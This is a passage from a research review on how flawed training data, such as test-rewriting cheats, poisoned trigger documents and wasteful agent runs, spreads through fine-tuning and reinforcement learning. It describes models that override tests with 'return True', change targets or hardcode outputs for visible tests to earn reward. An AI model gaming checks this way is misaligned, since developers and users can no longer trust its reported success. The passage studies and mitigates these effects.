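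Part of that rise was unrelated to deletion. A control teacher learned the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions such as archiving, and its students reached 6.9%. The plans were short and committed immediately to one action, which apparently taught students to act before investigating. In a longer test where agents could look around first, the biased students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control students and 6.4% for the untrained model.

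Results were inconsistent when the student was a different model from the teacher. Three Qwen students trained on the Llama teacher's plans chose destruction first in 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4% of tasks, compared with 16.2% before training. Dang and colleagues ran their control only on Llama students, so the format of the plans could explain the increases in Qwen.

### Do models learn reasons as well as outcomes?

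In remarks included in the post, Turner argues that the experiment supports a view he has held since 2022, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it rather than giving a model a goal to pursue. If so, two models that write the same honest program for different reasons will learn different things from being rewarded for it. Turner says this view led him to predict the result and encourage the research.

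The experiment fine-tuned the model on fixed examples, with no reward, so it supports the claim about reinforcement learning only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since RLVR also reinforces every token of an accepted response. But in RLVR the model would learn from traces it wrote without a hidden prompt, and those would presumably mention cheating less often unless the model was already inclined to cheat.

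Readers disputed how new the idea is, since safety researchers had long worried about models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. A more substantial objection is that the experiment tests only whether training on written reasoning makes the model write that reasoning more often. It doesn't test whether training also strengthens the internal computation that actually produced the answer. That remains plausible, but the written reasoning may not faithfully reflect that computation. Training favours whichever internal change most easily makes the given words more likely, which need not be the process that originally produced them.

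### Missed cheats and missing controls

With only 146 examples, a few undetected cheats could matter. Azarbal replied that the set was small enough for her to check many solutions by hand, and that she had searched the traces for words such as "incorrect" and "test". She found and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. One or two remaining cheats would still be about 1% of the set. A multiple-choice version of the experiment answers the objection better, because it needs no judge to identify cheating. In that version, where the researchers first saw the effect, the model reasons and then picks either an honest or a special-cased program.

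The filter may also bias which problems survive. If problems that invite cheating drop out, the remaining reasoning about cheating may come from problems where cheating is unattractive. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias considerably. If the model cheats on a problem 80% of the time, the filter removes all ten solutions only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), though this rises to 60% at a cheating rate of 95%. Dang and colleagues similarly suggest that the choice of tasks that survive their own filter might carry information about the teacher, which nobody could detect by inspecting plans one at a time. Their filter removed 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. In their larger models, though, the trait still transferred when the filter kept most of the data.

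The most useful missing control is to train on the programs without the reasoning traces. If cheating still rose, visible reasoning could not be the whole cause. Two readers guessed that the effect would mostly vanish, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. Commenting later on a similar experiment, she wrote that visible reasoning and hidden transfer probably both contributed and still needed to be separated. She suggested removing the reasoning or having another model rewrite it, but noted that much of any hidden signal would also be in the reasoning, so removing it would remove both causes. Rewriting has a problem too, because Tang and Yen found that their effect survived when another model rewrote the responses, and that the rewriter could add its own bias.

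*Conditional misalignment* (2026) compares training with and without reasoning traces, but on answers that are themselves bad. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately misaligned answers from Qwen3-32B, and bad behaviour spread less to other situations when the reasoning was included. They had proposed that a trace can give a harmless explanation for a bad answer, for instance that the user wanted an incorrect one. In the coding experiment, by contrast, a good answer follows questionable reasoning. Traces can evidently help or harm depending on how they frame the outcome, so this result cannot replace the missing control.

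Azarbal and others later reversed re-contextualization by generating solutions with prompts that discourage cheating and training on them with neutral or permissive prompts. Azarbal reports that this reduced cheating. The result fits the idea that the mismatch between the two prompts drives the effect in either direction, but it does not show whether the reasoning traces transmit the effect.

The original experiment also used a single mix of innocent and suspicious traces, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with the share of suspicious ones. The closest evidence is Azarbal's remark that stricter filters on the reasoning reduced misalignment without eliminating it in a similar experiment she was discussing. She predicted that in her own experiment, halving the share of traces that mention tests would cut the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The lower figure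 for GPT-4o-mini would make sense if some of its extra cheating came from hidden transfer, which removing suspicious traces would not stop.

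## Training sets in which about 1% of coding solutions cheat

In the experiment on faulty tests, some of the reasoning was suspect, but none of the training programs cheated. In a more ordinary pipeline, programs may cheat, because an outcome filter will keep one that passes its tests by rewriting them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions that had passed such a filter, about 1.2% of which had cheated. The models almost never cheated after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning, one of them cheated on 96% of problems.

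### A test the model can edit

The task is the number game Countdown, set up as a small coding project with two files. `solution.py` lists the numbers and the target and leaves a blank for the expression. `test.py` checks that the expression uses each number exactly once and equals the target. The model is asked to return edited versions of both files, so it can change either, and the prompt doesn't forbid editing the test. The model is also told that it will be rewarded only if the test passes and the format is right.

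Khalifa and colleagues define two rewards:

- visible reward = 1 if the returned `test.py` accepts the returned solution, and 0 otherwise
- true reward = 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers, and 0 otherwise

A solution cheats if its visible reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The researchers used the visible reward for reinforcement learning, plus a basic reward for formatting. They used the true reward only to measure the models' behavior.

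In one problem, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target is 57. A trained model tried a few combinations, gave up, replaced the body of the test with `return True` and submitted an empty expression. Another model calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

The training data came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which wrote about 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Keeping every solution with a visible reward of 1 left 15,599, including about 187 that cheated.

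A cheating solution in Countdown-Code fails the task and counts as a success only because the filter relies on a test that the model was free to rewrite. Running the original test would have removed all 187 without anyone reading the reasoning. The bakery problem is different because its solution reasons badly but correctly concludes that 30 rolls remain. The reasoning in a cheating solution can also describe the cheat openly, as when the model that submitted an empty expression wrote that it would override the test. The experiment therefore measures the harm from a weak outcome check and provides much less evidence about bad reasoning behind correct outcomes.

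### From near zero to 96%

Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters without fine-tuning them beforehand. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the game.

They then fine-tuned the models that had stayed honest on the 15,599 solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. All of them started with cheating rates near zero. A model that copied its training data perfectly would cheat only about 1% of the time, so these low rates don't show that the models had learned nothing from the cheats. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. In a final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most likely next token, and on 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. In both models the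 true reward fell as cheating increased, so cheating was replacing a skill they already had.

Other models cheated less. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B stayed under 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that susceptibility depends on size, architecture and original training data. The effect of size is hard to judge from this experiment because they used lightweight fine-tuning for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but updated every weight in the smaller ones.

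The demonstrations seem to have taught the model a method of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's cheats, modified the test file in almost every case. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was not trained on any, cheated on 61% of problems, always by changing the target. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The evidence that 1.2% is enough comes mainly from comparing fine-tuned models with models that were not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on any data may change what a model explores later, so a model fine-tuned on only the roughly 15,400 honest solutions would be a closer control. Still, the 187 cheating examples were probably responsible, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the cheat the model learned matches the one they demonstrated.

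### Cheating on ordinary coding problems

Khalifa and colleagues next tested four of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. When a program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, they used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether the program cheated or was simply wrong.

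Some of the cheats are blatant. One model was asked for the largest number below *n* that divides *n*, with visible tests for 3 and 7. It wrote a function that always returns 1 and commented that this was to make the test pass. Another solution was supposed to add up transformed numbers from a list, but it returned 6 for the first visible list, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else.

After reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code, the judge found cheating in about 41% of Qwen3-8B's programs that passed the visible tests, 17% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's and 12% of Llama-3.1-8B's. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, the rates were 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10% for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, so the exact rates are uncertain.

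Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated at Countdown. But among its HumanEval programs that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, the share judged to be cheating rose from zero to 56% after fine-tuning, then fell to 41% after reinforcement learning. These percentages may rest on few programs, but they suggest that a low cheating rate on the training task is poor evidence that the demonstrations had no effect. The drop also conflicts with Khalifa and colleagues' summary that reinforcement learning increased cheating in every model.

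### Does the share or the number matter?

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the resistant small models had just seen too few cheats by building training sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% cheats. Even at 5%, cheating reliably emerged during reinforcement learning, and it reached about 80% in Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that the ratio of cheating to honest examples plays a big role in whether cheating emerges.

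Within these three sets, the effect of the cheating ratio can't be separated from the effect of the number of cheats. Each set has 2,000 examples, so raising the ratio from 5% to 10% to 20% also raises the number of cheats from 100 to 200 to 400. The original data held only about 187 cheats, and the paper doesn't explain where 200 or 400 would have come from. One version of the paper describes making the sets by discarding honest examples, but that would keep the number of cheats at about 187 and shrink the sets to about 3,700, 1,900 and 900 examples.

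Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed under 20% after training on the original set, which had about 187 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after training on a set with 100 cheats among 2,000. The rate was at least four times as high with roughly half as many cheats, so the number of cheats can't be the only factor.

But more than the ratio changed. The large set also contained eight times as many honest solutions, and at the reported settings of five passes through the data in batches of 16, it gave the model about 4,900 updates instead of 625. A model with less practice at honest Countdown probably starts reinforcement learning with a lower success rate, which makes cheating comparatively more rewarding. The experiment also lacked a 2,000-example set without cheats, so some of the 80% could come from brief fine-tuning of any kind. A cleaner test would hold the cheats at 100,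 vary the honest examples from a few hundred to 15,000, and match the number of updates.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack worked when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples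 to 100,000.

Khalifa and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their use of much smaller models. That explanation is unlikely, because their models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, well within the range that Souly and colleagues covered.

The kind of clean data is a better explanation. In their fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues matched each harmful request that had a trigger and a compliant answer with one that had no trigger and a refusal. Bad examples therefore always made up 50% of the harmful requests, the examples that bear on the behaviour, even as the ordinary, harmless instruction data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In Countdown-Code, every honest example answers the same kind of prompt as the cheats and shows the model an alternative. Adding honest examples dilutes the cheating directly, and no trigger phrase separates the two.

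*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) supports this, though its experiment did not use reinforcement learning. Epifano fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 605 demonstrations of gaming a stated grading criterion, mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. The model's score for such gaming on new tasks rose from 20.9 to 63.5 on a 100-point scale. Deleting 151 of the bad examples, a quarter of them, changed the score by 0.2 points. Replacing those 151 with honest answers to the same tasks lowered it by 21 points, even though the same 454 bad examples remained in both cases. This gives developers who find cheats in a dataset a reason to replace them with honest solutions, if they can get them, instead of just deleting them.

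Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of bad data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of bad examples and their share of the training data. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These lists were the bad data. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after they fine-tuned it on 5,000 of them. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the instruction, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were bad and vanished when all of them were. Among 100,000 clean lists, about 500 bad ones were needed for the effect to appear.

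Their explanation is that the model learns from the clean lists what distinguishes the bad ones. If every list is for Michael, the model can attribute the German influence to the number task. Once it also sees other users' lists with the same task but no German influence, only the name could explain the difference. When they removed the names, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

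It isn't clear whether cheats in a real pipeline carry such a marker. O4-mini cheated when it was stuck, so a student could learn to cheat only when stuck. Honest solutions all end in success, so they would do little to prevent this. If that happens, neither a percentage nor a count would be a safe limit on its own.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads this flaw

Reinforcement learning repaired the models that Misra and colleagues had trained on corrupted arithmetic, but it made several of Khalifa and colleagues' models much worse. The results differed because a wrong sum usually gets no reward, while rewriting a test always gets full reward.

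Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO with eight attempts per problem. Leaving aside the formatting reward, a cheat scores +1 if three honest attempts also pass, and about +2.6 if the other seven attempts all fail. Training therefore reinforces cheating most on the problems the model can't solve. Cheating is also more reliable. If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, their average reward is 0.4, compared with 1 for rewriting the test.

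Training can reinforce cheating even when the model rarely cheats. With 32 problems per update and eight attempts at each, a model that cheats 1% of the time produces two or three cheats per update on average.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the share of cheats grows. Let *q* be the share of accepted responses that cheat. Let *s*(cheat), *s*(correct) and *s*(rejected) be the directions in which changing the model's parameters makes each kind of response more likely. In an idealised version of training with very small steps, *q* rises exactly when this quantity is positive:

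[*s*(cheat) − *s*(correct)] · [*s*(correct) − *s*(rejected)] + *q* × |*s*(cheat) − *s*(correct)|²

The second term is never negative and grows with *q*, so cheating can lead to more cheating. The first term reflects whether learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also makes cheating more likely. It can be negative, and if it is negative enough, cheating decreases. Amplification is therefore possible but not inevitable, which at least allows for a case like Llama-3.1-8B.

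The number of problems a shortcut works on also matters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. In every run, the checker accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer to each problem, but the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Afterwards, the figure was 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one.

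A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so most of the training signal makes a wrong answer less likely if it is accepted on one problem and rejected on 63, whereas no signal counters one that is accepted on every problem. This difference disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters. The direction of change was less dependable than the gap between the two cases. The 16% is an average of ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%, and with a larger step size the shared wrong answer gained 60 points.

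This result helps sort the flaws found in real solutions, although it comes from a toy model. Writing 6 × 8 = 42 earns reward only when a second mistake happens to cancel it, and it loses reward on other problems, so reinforcement learning should remove it. Rewriting the test, by contrast, works on every Countdown problem. Some mathematical flaws, such as forgetting to check for division by zero, also rarely lose reward, so rewarding final answers puts almost no pressure on a model to stop making them.

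The same pattern appeared when answers were graded against a written list of criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on science answers that a teacher had written to satisfy such a list, then running reinforcement learning on the grades. The model's responses increasingly included statements that they met the criteria, without the content to support them. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for a model prepared by a different kind of distillation. When the grader was instructed to ignore such statements, the first model's score dropped from 0.83 to 0.40, while the second's barely changed.

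### What reduces the cheating, and at what cost

A direct remedy is to subtract reward when a model cheats. In Khalifa and colleagues' tests, larger penalties during Countdown training also lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating on HumanEval and LeetCode. But a penalty requires some way of recognising cheating, which is easy in Countdown because anyone can rerun the original test. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that in environments where a monitor catches only some of the cheating, both penalties and filtering removed the cheating the monitor could detect but left high rates of cheating it couldn't.

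A developer also can't find the missed cheats by studying the training run more closely. Moya and colleagues prove that when the faulty check is the only source of information about correctness, the full record of prompts, responses and rewards looks the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. They also devised a correction that uses true correctness labels for a sample of accepted responses. It reversed a decline in correctness in a language model, but it requires checking that sample properly.

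Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that cheating is allowed. Khalifa and colleagues added a note to the training prompt explaining that the test could be overridden. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly every problem with the note, but almost never when it was removed after training. However, a model that cheats on nearly every training problem is rarely rewarded for doing arithmetic, so it probably learns little of what the training was meant to teach.

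The model may also keep misbehaving when it sees the inoculation prompt. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating under such a prompt, then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. Its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned 6.7% of the time, not much above the 4.3% rate before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the 970 training examples cheated and the rest were honest answers under a normal prompt. This second model's rate was 9.5% under a similar prompt it had never seen, and under the normal prompt it was no different from the rate before fine-tuning. A pipeline that adds an inoculation prompt only to examples known to cheat would create the same contrast between cheating examples with the prompt and honest examples without it.

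In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a much higher share of cheating demonstrations on Countdown-Code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 15,000 demonstrations from o4-mini, of which about 1,500 (10%) cheated. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced cheating rates above 96%. A penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, a common safeguard, made no real difference at either strength they tried. The demonstrations don't account for all of the cheating, since the same model reached 61% without any demonstrations in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

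Their method trains a second model, a discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrations from the first model's accepted outputs. The first model's reward is the visible reward multiplied by the discriminator's estimate that the output is a demonstration. Cheating fell to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as with training on the true reward. Multiplying was important because when the researchers added the two rewards instead, a cheating output could still receive some reward for passing the test after the discriminator had recognised it.

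The discriminator learns only that cheating is rarer among the demonstrations than among the model's outputs, not that it is wrong. An ideal discriminator would score each type of output by dividing its share of the demonstrations by the sum of its share of the demonstrations and its share of the model's outputs. If 10% of the demonstrations cheat and the model has drifted to cheating 50% of the time, a cheating solution scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, so the model moves back towards honesty. In the actual run, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to near zero.

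By the same formula, the pressure against cheating disappears once the model cheats at the rate found in the demonstrations. An ideal discriminator would therefore allow about 10% cheating, and the 1% that Damani and colleagues observed is lower than their theory predicts. They don't claim that the method will always prevent cheating, and it could fail if most of the demonstrations contained cheating. It also requires training a second model of the same size alongside the first, and they report that this kind of training is unstable and took considerable engineering to control.

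## Agent runs that pass the tests through a poor process

The cheating solutions in Countdown-Code passed because the model had rewritten the test. A coding agent can also follow a poor process while leaving the tests alone and fixing the bug. It may retry similar edits until one passes, or change a file before it has any evidence that the bug is there. An outcome filter keeps these runs because the final code passes the tests.

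A run is a series of steps, each with a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is what the model writes before it acts, the action is a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, and the observation is what the computer returns. In fine-tuning, the student learns to write the thoughts and actions but not the observations, which it only reads.

### A hundred steps for a one-line fix

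*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-4.1 fixed a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The fix adds `using=db` to one call so that Django saves a record to the right database.

| Steps | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Listed translation folders, which had nothing to do with the bug |
| 2–3 | Searched for the right file and read it |
| 4 | Tried an edit that failed because the text to be replaced wasn't in the file |
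| 5–6 | Checked, then made the correct edit |
| 7–42 | Went on exploring |
| 43 | Ran the relevant tests, which passed |
| 44–100 | Read the same folders again and again |

The agent had the right fix at step 6 and confirmed it at step 43, but the run used 2.6 million tokens. The run's logic is mostly sound, but it is wasteful. A student that imitated it would learn how to find and fix the bug, but also to keep working long after the task was done.

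### How AgentLens scores a run

Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 issues from SWE-bench Verified, all using the OpenHands agent framework. They scored the 1,815 runs on the 47 issues that had at least five passing runs.

Their program labels each action in a run as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then merges several other passing runs on the same issue into a branching map of known routes. Of the 100 points, 65 depend on how closely the run being scored matches those routes. Another 25 are for moving forward from exploring to editing to checking, with deductions for going back or blindly repeating an action. Every passing run gets the last 10.

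A passing run is "ideal" if it scores at least 70, "solid" from 47 to 70, and "lucky" below 47. The lower cutoff comes from a pilot study in which a threshold of about 46, on a differently weighted score, best separated passing runs from failing ones. A lucky pass is therefore roughly a passing run that scored like a failing one. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were ideal, 785 (69.1%) solid and 122 (10.7%) lucky.

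| Model | Runs that passed | Passing runs judged lucky |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% |

In about half of Opus 4.6's lucky passes, the run was very short, and the model made an edit and stopped without checking it, while GPT-4.1's lucky passes came mostly from trial and error.

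### Bad reasoning or only waste?

The program sorts lucky passes into five kinds.

| Kind | Lucky passes | Average steps | Average steps judged wasted | Runs with no checking step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and unchecked | 19 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 19 |
| Trial and error | 42 | 35.6 | 19.6 | 17 |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 18 |
| Excessive exploring | 5 | 50.4 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Valid but unusual route | 15 | 15.5 | 0.7 | 2 |

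The score is a poor measure of waste. Ideal runs contained redundant steps more often than lucky ones (57% against 25%), and they also looped more often. Lucky runs stood out only for longer blind retries, which wasted 11.4 steps against 2.7 in ideal runs. The program also misses obvious waste. The Django run is one of five in the "excessive exploring" row, and its 57 steps after the tests passed would alone bring the average for those five runs to 11.4, but the reported average is 3.2.

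It measures reasoning even less directly, because it scores only the actions, not whether the thoughts make sense. Most of the score depends on how closely a run resembles other passing runs, so an unusual but sound approach loses points. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this for the 15 runs in the last row, and leaving those out lowers the lucky rate to 9.4%. When they rebuilt the maps from a different selection of passing runs, the rate was 8.3%.

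Some of the other lucky runs look acceptable too. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex first searched the wrong folder of the plotting library Matplotlib, then found the right file, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, made a single correct edit and tested it. The program classified the run as trial and error and counted 12 of its 18 steps as wasted.

The program infers that a fix is "incomplete" largely from its low overlap with other runs, without running any further tests. If the label is right, the run is a wrong fix that passed the tests, like those Zhang and colleagues found, rather than a flawed success.

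One issue in the Requests library accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes, and at least two runs listed as passing on that issue never edited the source code. SWE-bench tests a fix with tests that fail without it, so these runs should have failed. Either the logs are incomplete or the tests for that issue are unreliable.

The 10.7% is therefore a rough estimate of how many successes look unusual. Sahoo and colleagues have not trained a model on these runs, but they propose fine-tuning the same model on equal numbers of high-scoring and randomly chosen passing runs.

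### Training on the cleanest and dirtiest passing runs

No experiment on agents appears to have raised the share of poor but passing runs step by step, as Misra and colleagues did with arithmetic. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*. They started with 155,144 passing runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, kept the 38,382 that were short enough to train on, and scored each one automatically. A run scores higher if the agent narrows its search, acts in line with its stated thoughts, and tries something different after an error. The scoring also flags a run as "dirty" if the agent stops early, never makes a real edit, or keeps repeating a command or an error.

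They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on different sets of 1,024 passing runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training runs | Dirty runs | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1.0% | 27.6% |
| Highest scores, with lengths matched to the random set | – | 27.0% |
| Random | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Lowest scores | 64.3% | 21.8% |
| Cleanest by the dirty flag alone | – | 25.2% |
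| Shortest | – | 24.2% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | – | 28.4% |
| No fine-tuning | – | 24.4% |

Every run in the lowest-scoring set had passed its tests, yet the model scored 2.6 points lower after training on them than before. Run length doesn't explain the pattern, since choosing the shortest runs didn't help and matching lengths removed little of the gain. However, Li and colleagues trained each model only once, and the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 2.7 points. Only the 5.8-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring sets is clearly larger than that.

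The dirty flag itself seems to matter little at ordinary levels. Most of the pool had no flag, so the set chosen by the flag alone presumably contained no dirty runs. Reducing the dirty share from 13.6% to roughly zero gained 0.4 points, or two issues out of 500. The loss is larger at 64.3% dirty, but the runs in that set also scored badly on everything else.

The part of the score most relevant to this question is the match between thoughts and actions. When Li and colleagues selected a new set without it, the trained model solved only 23.0%. This suggests that thoughts that don't fit the actions make poor training data. The check is crude, though. It uses a word list to see whether, for example, a thought that announces an edit is followed by an edit, and it doesn't assess whether the edit is a good idea.

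Worse reasoning can therefore get a higher score. For one issue in mypy, a Python type checker, two runs passed the tests. One traced a timing-dependent crash to a missing flag and fixed it with one line. The other duplicated some code and didn't fix the timing fault, but it scored higher.

Smaller models show less of an effect. Li and colleagues saw no stable differences with a 7-billion-parameter model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) used a model of the same size and measured how well it predicted unseen runs, because such models solve almost no SWE-bench issues. Increasing the number of randomly chosen training runs from 500 to 1,000 cut the loss by 12.6%, while using the best-scoring runs instead of random ones cut it by less than 1%. With 2,000 training runs, the advantage of using the best-scoring ones grew to 3.6%, but only on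 test runs picked by the same score. On a random selection of the remaining test runs, the advantage disappeared (a loss of 0.3943 against 0.3939), so the model may have learned only the style of the runs it was trained on.

### Runs built from the reference patch

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) builds better runs instead of choosing among finished ones. Each issue in the training set comes with the patch a human developer wrote. The method, P2T, uses the patch to work out what an agent would need to discover before it could justify the fix, typically about 18 facts and intermediate results.

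A teacher model that can't see the patch then works on the issue ten steps at a time. A second model may rewrite one of the ten steps to steer the teacher towards a fact it could discover next. The rewritten step must name only files and functions that have already come up, and a judge model must find that its reasoning follows from what the run has shown so far. The program keeps the shortest continuation that makes enough progress. The finished run enters the dataset only if its patch passes the tests.

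One example comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. A function that lists firewall rules ignored the user's filter because one line read it incorrectly. On its own, the teacher looked for the fault in another part of the program, rewrote code there and broke an existing test. P2T inserted one step in which the agent decides to check how a neighbouring function reads its filters. The teacher saw that this function used a standard helper, read the helper, confirmed that similar functions used it too, and changed only the faulty line.

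The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Coder students on runs from two teachers. The comparison set contains only runs that the same teachers produced unaided and that passed the tests. Those teachers failed on 65% to 70% of the training issues, so the comparison set was far smaller than the P2T set, which had about 1,800 runs. The "same number" column uses a random subset of P2T runs as large as the comparison set. All figures are percentages of SWE-bench Verified issues solved.

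| Student and teacher | Passing runs | Passing runs, errors masked | P2T, same number | P2T, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 39.6 | 40.6 | 42.4 | 50.4 |
| 32B, GLM-5 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.0 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| 14B, GLM-5 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 42.8 |

Most of the gain seems to come from access to the patch. With equal numbers of runs, P2T is ahead by only 0.8 to 2.8 points, and part of that lead may reflect a different mix of issues. The other 5.6 to 9.8 points appear when the student is also trained on the remaining runs, many of them on issues the teacher couldn't solve unaided. Information from the patch makes those runs possible. When the researchers showed the Qwen teacher everything P2T had derived from the patch, but not the patch itself, its success rate on the training issues rose from 29% to 94%.

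Choosing shorter runs contributes less. Picking at random among equally effective continuations, instead of taking the shortest, gave runs with 7% more steps and lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's score from 50.4% to 48.8%. A developer without the patch can get some of the benefit by sampling more. When the researchers ran the teacher four times on each issue and kept the shortest passing run, the student scored 43.2%, slightly more than with the P2T set of the same size. The four attempts also solved a few more issues than one attempt did, so shortness can't explain all of the improvement.

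The best evidence about reasoning comes from switching off the two checks on rewritten steps. The runs still had to pass the tests, but they could now contain references to files the agent hadn't seen or claims about causes it hadn't established, so they are flawed but successful in this report's sense. Training on them lowered the larger student's score from 50.4% to 43.2%. The smaller student's score fell 8.2 points to about 35%, below the 36.0% it reached with ordinary passing runs.

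The share of unsupported steps in the data was probably low. The program commits five steps at a time, so at most about one step in five was a rewrite, and the check for unseen names rejected only 13.4% of rewrites. But the paper doesn't give the judge model's rejection rate or count the unsupported steps that ended up in the data. Without the checks, the selection rule may also favour leaps, because they make quick progress.

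Even the checked runs aren't entirely faithful. In the moto example, the inserted thought describes the detour as a natural next thing to look at. That is true, but the detour was chosen because the patch had shown where it would lead. This resembles the rationalization step in STaR, except that P2T makes the agent find the evidence before it states the conclusion.

### Leaving bad steps out of the loss

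A developer can also keep a whole run and train on only part of it. Each step *t* gets a mask *m*ₜ, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one:

loss = − Σₜ *m*ₜ log p(thought and action at step *t* | everything before it)

The student still reads the bad steps, so it can learn how to recover from them, but training doesn't push it to produce them.

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) masks any step that causes an error message, except for errors from running tests or reproducing the bug, which are a normal part of debugging. It reports a gain of more than 2 points. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a similar mask that also covers redundant steps. When *From Patches to Trajectories* applied the SWE-Lego mask to its own passing runs, the gain was smaller, from 0 to 1.0 points across eight comparisons on two benchmarks. A mask based on error messages covers mistyped commands but usually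 misses edits to the wrong file, because most of them produce no error.

Masking helped far more on web tasks, where a model graded every step. In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's computer-use agent attempt 1,326 tasks on live websites 16 times each, and kept the 13,338 runs that GPT-4o judged successful. o4-mini scored each step from 0 to 10, and fewer than half the steps in these runs scored above 5.

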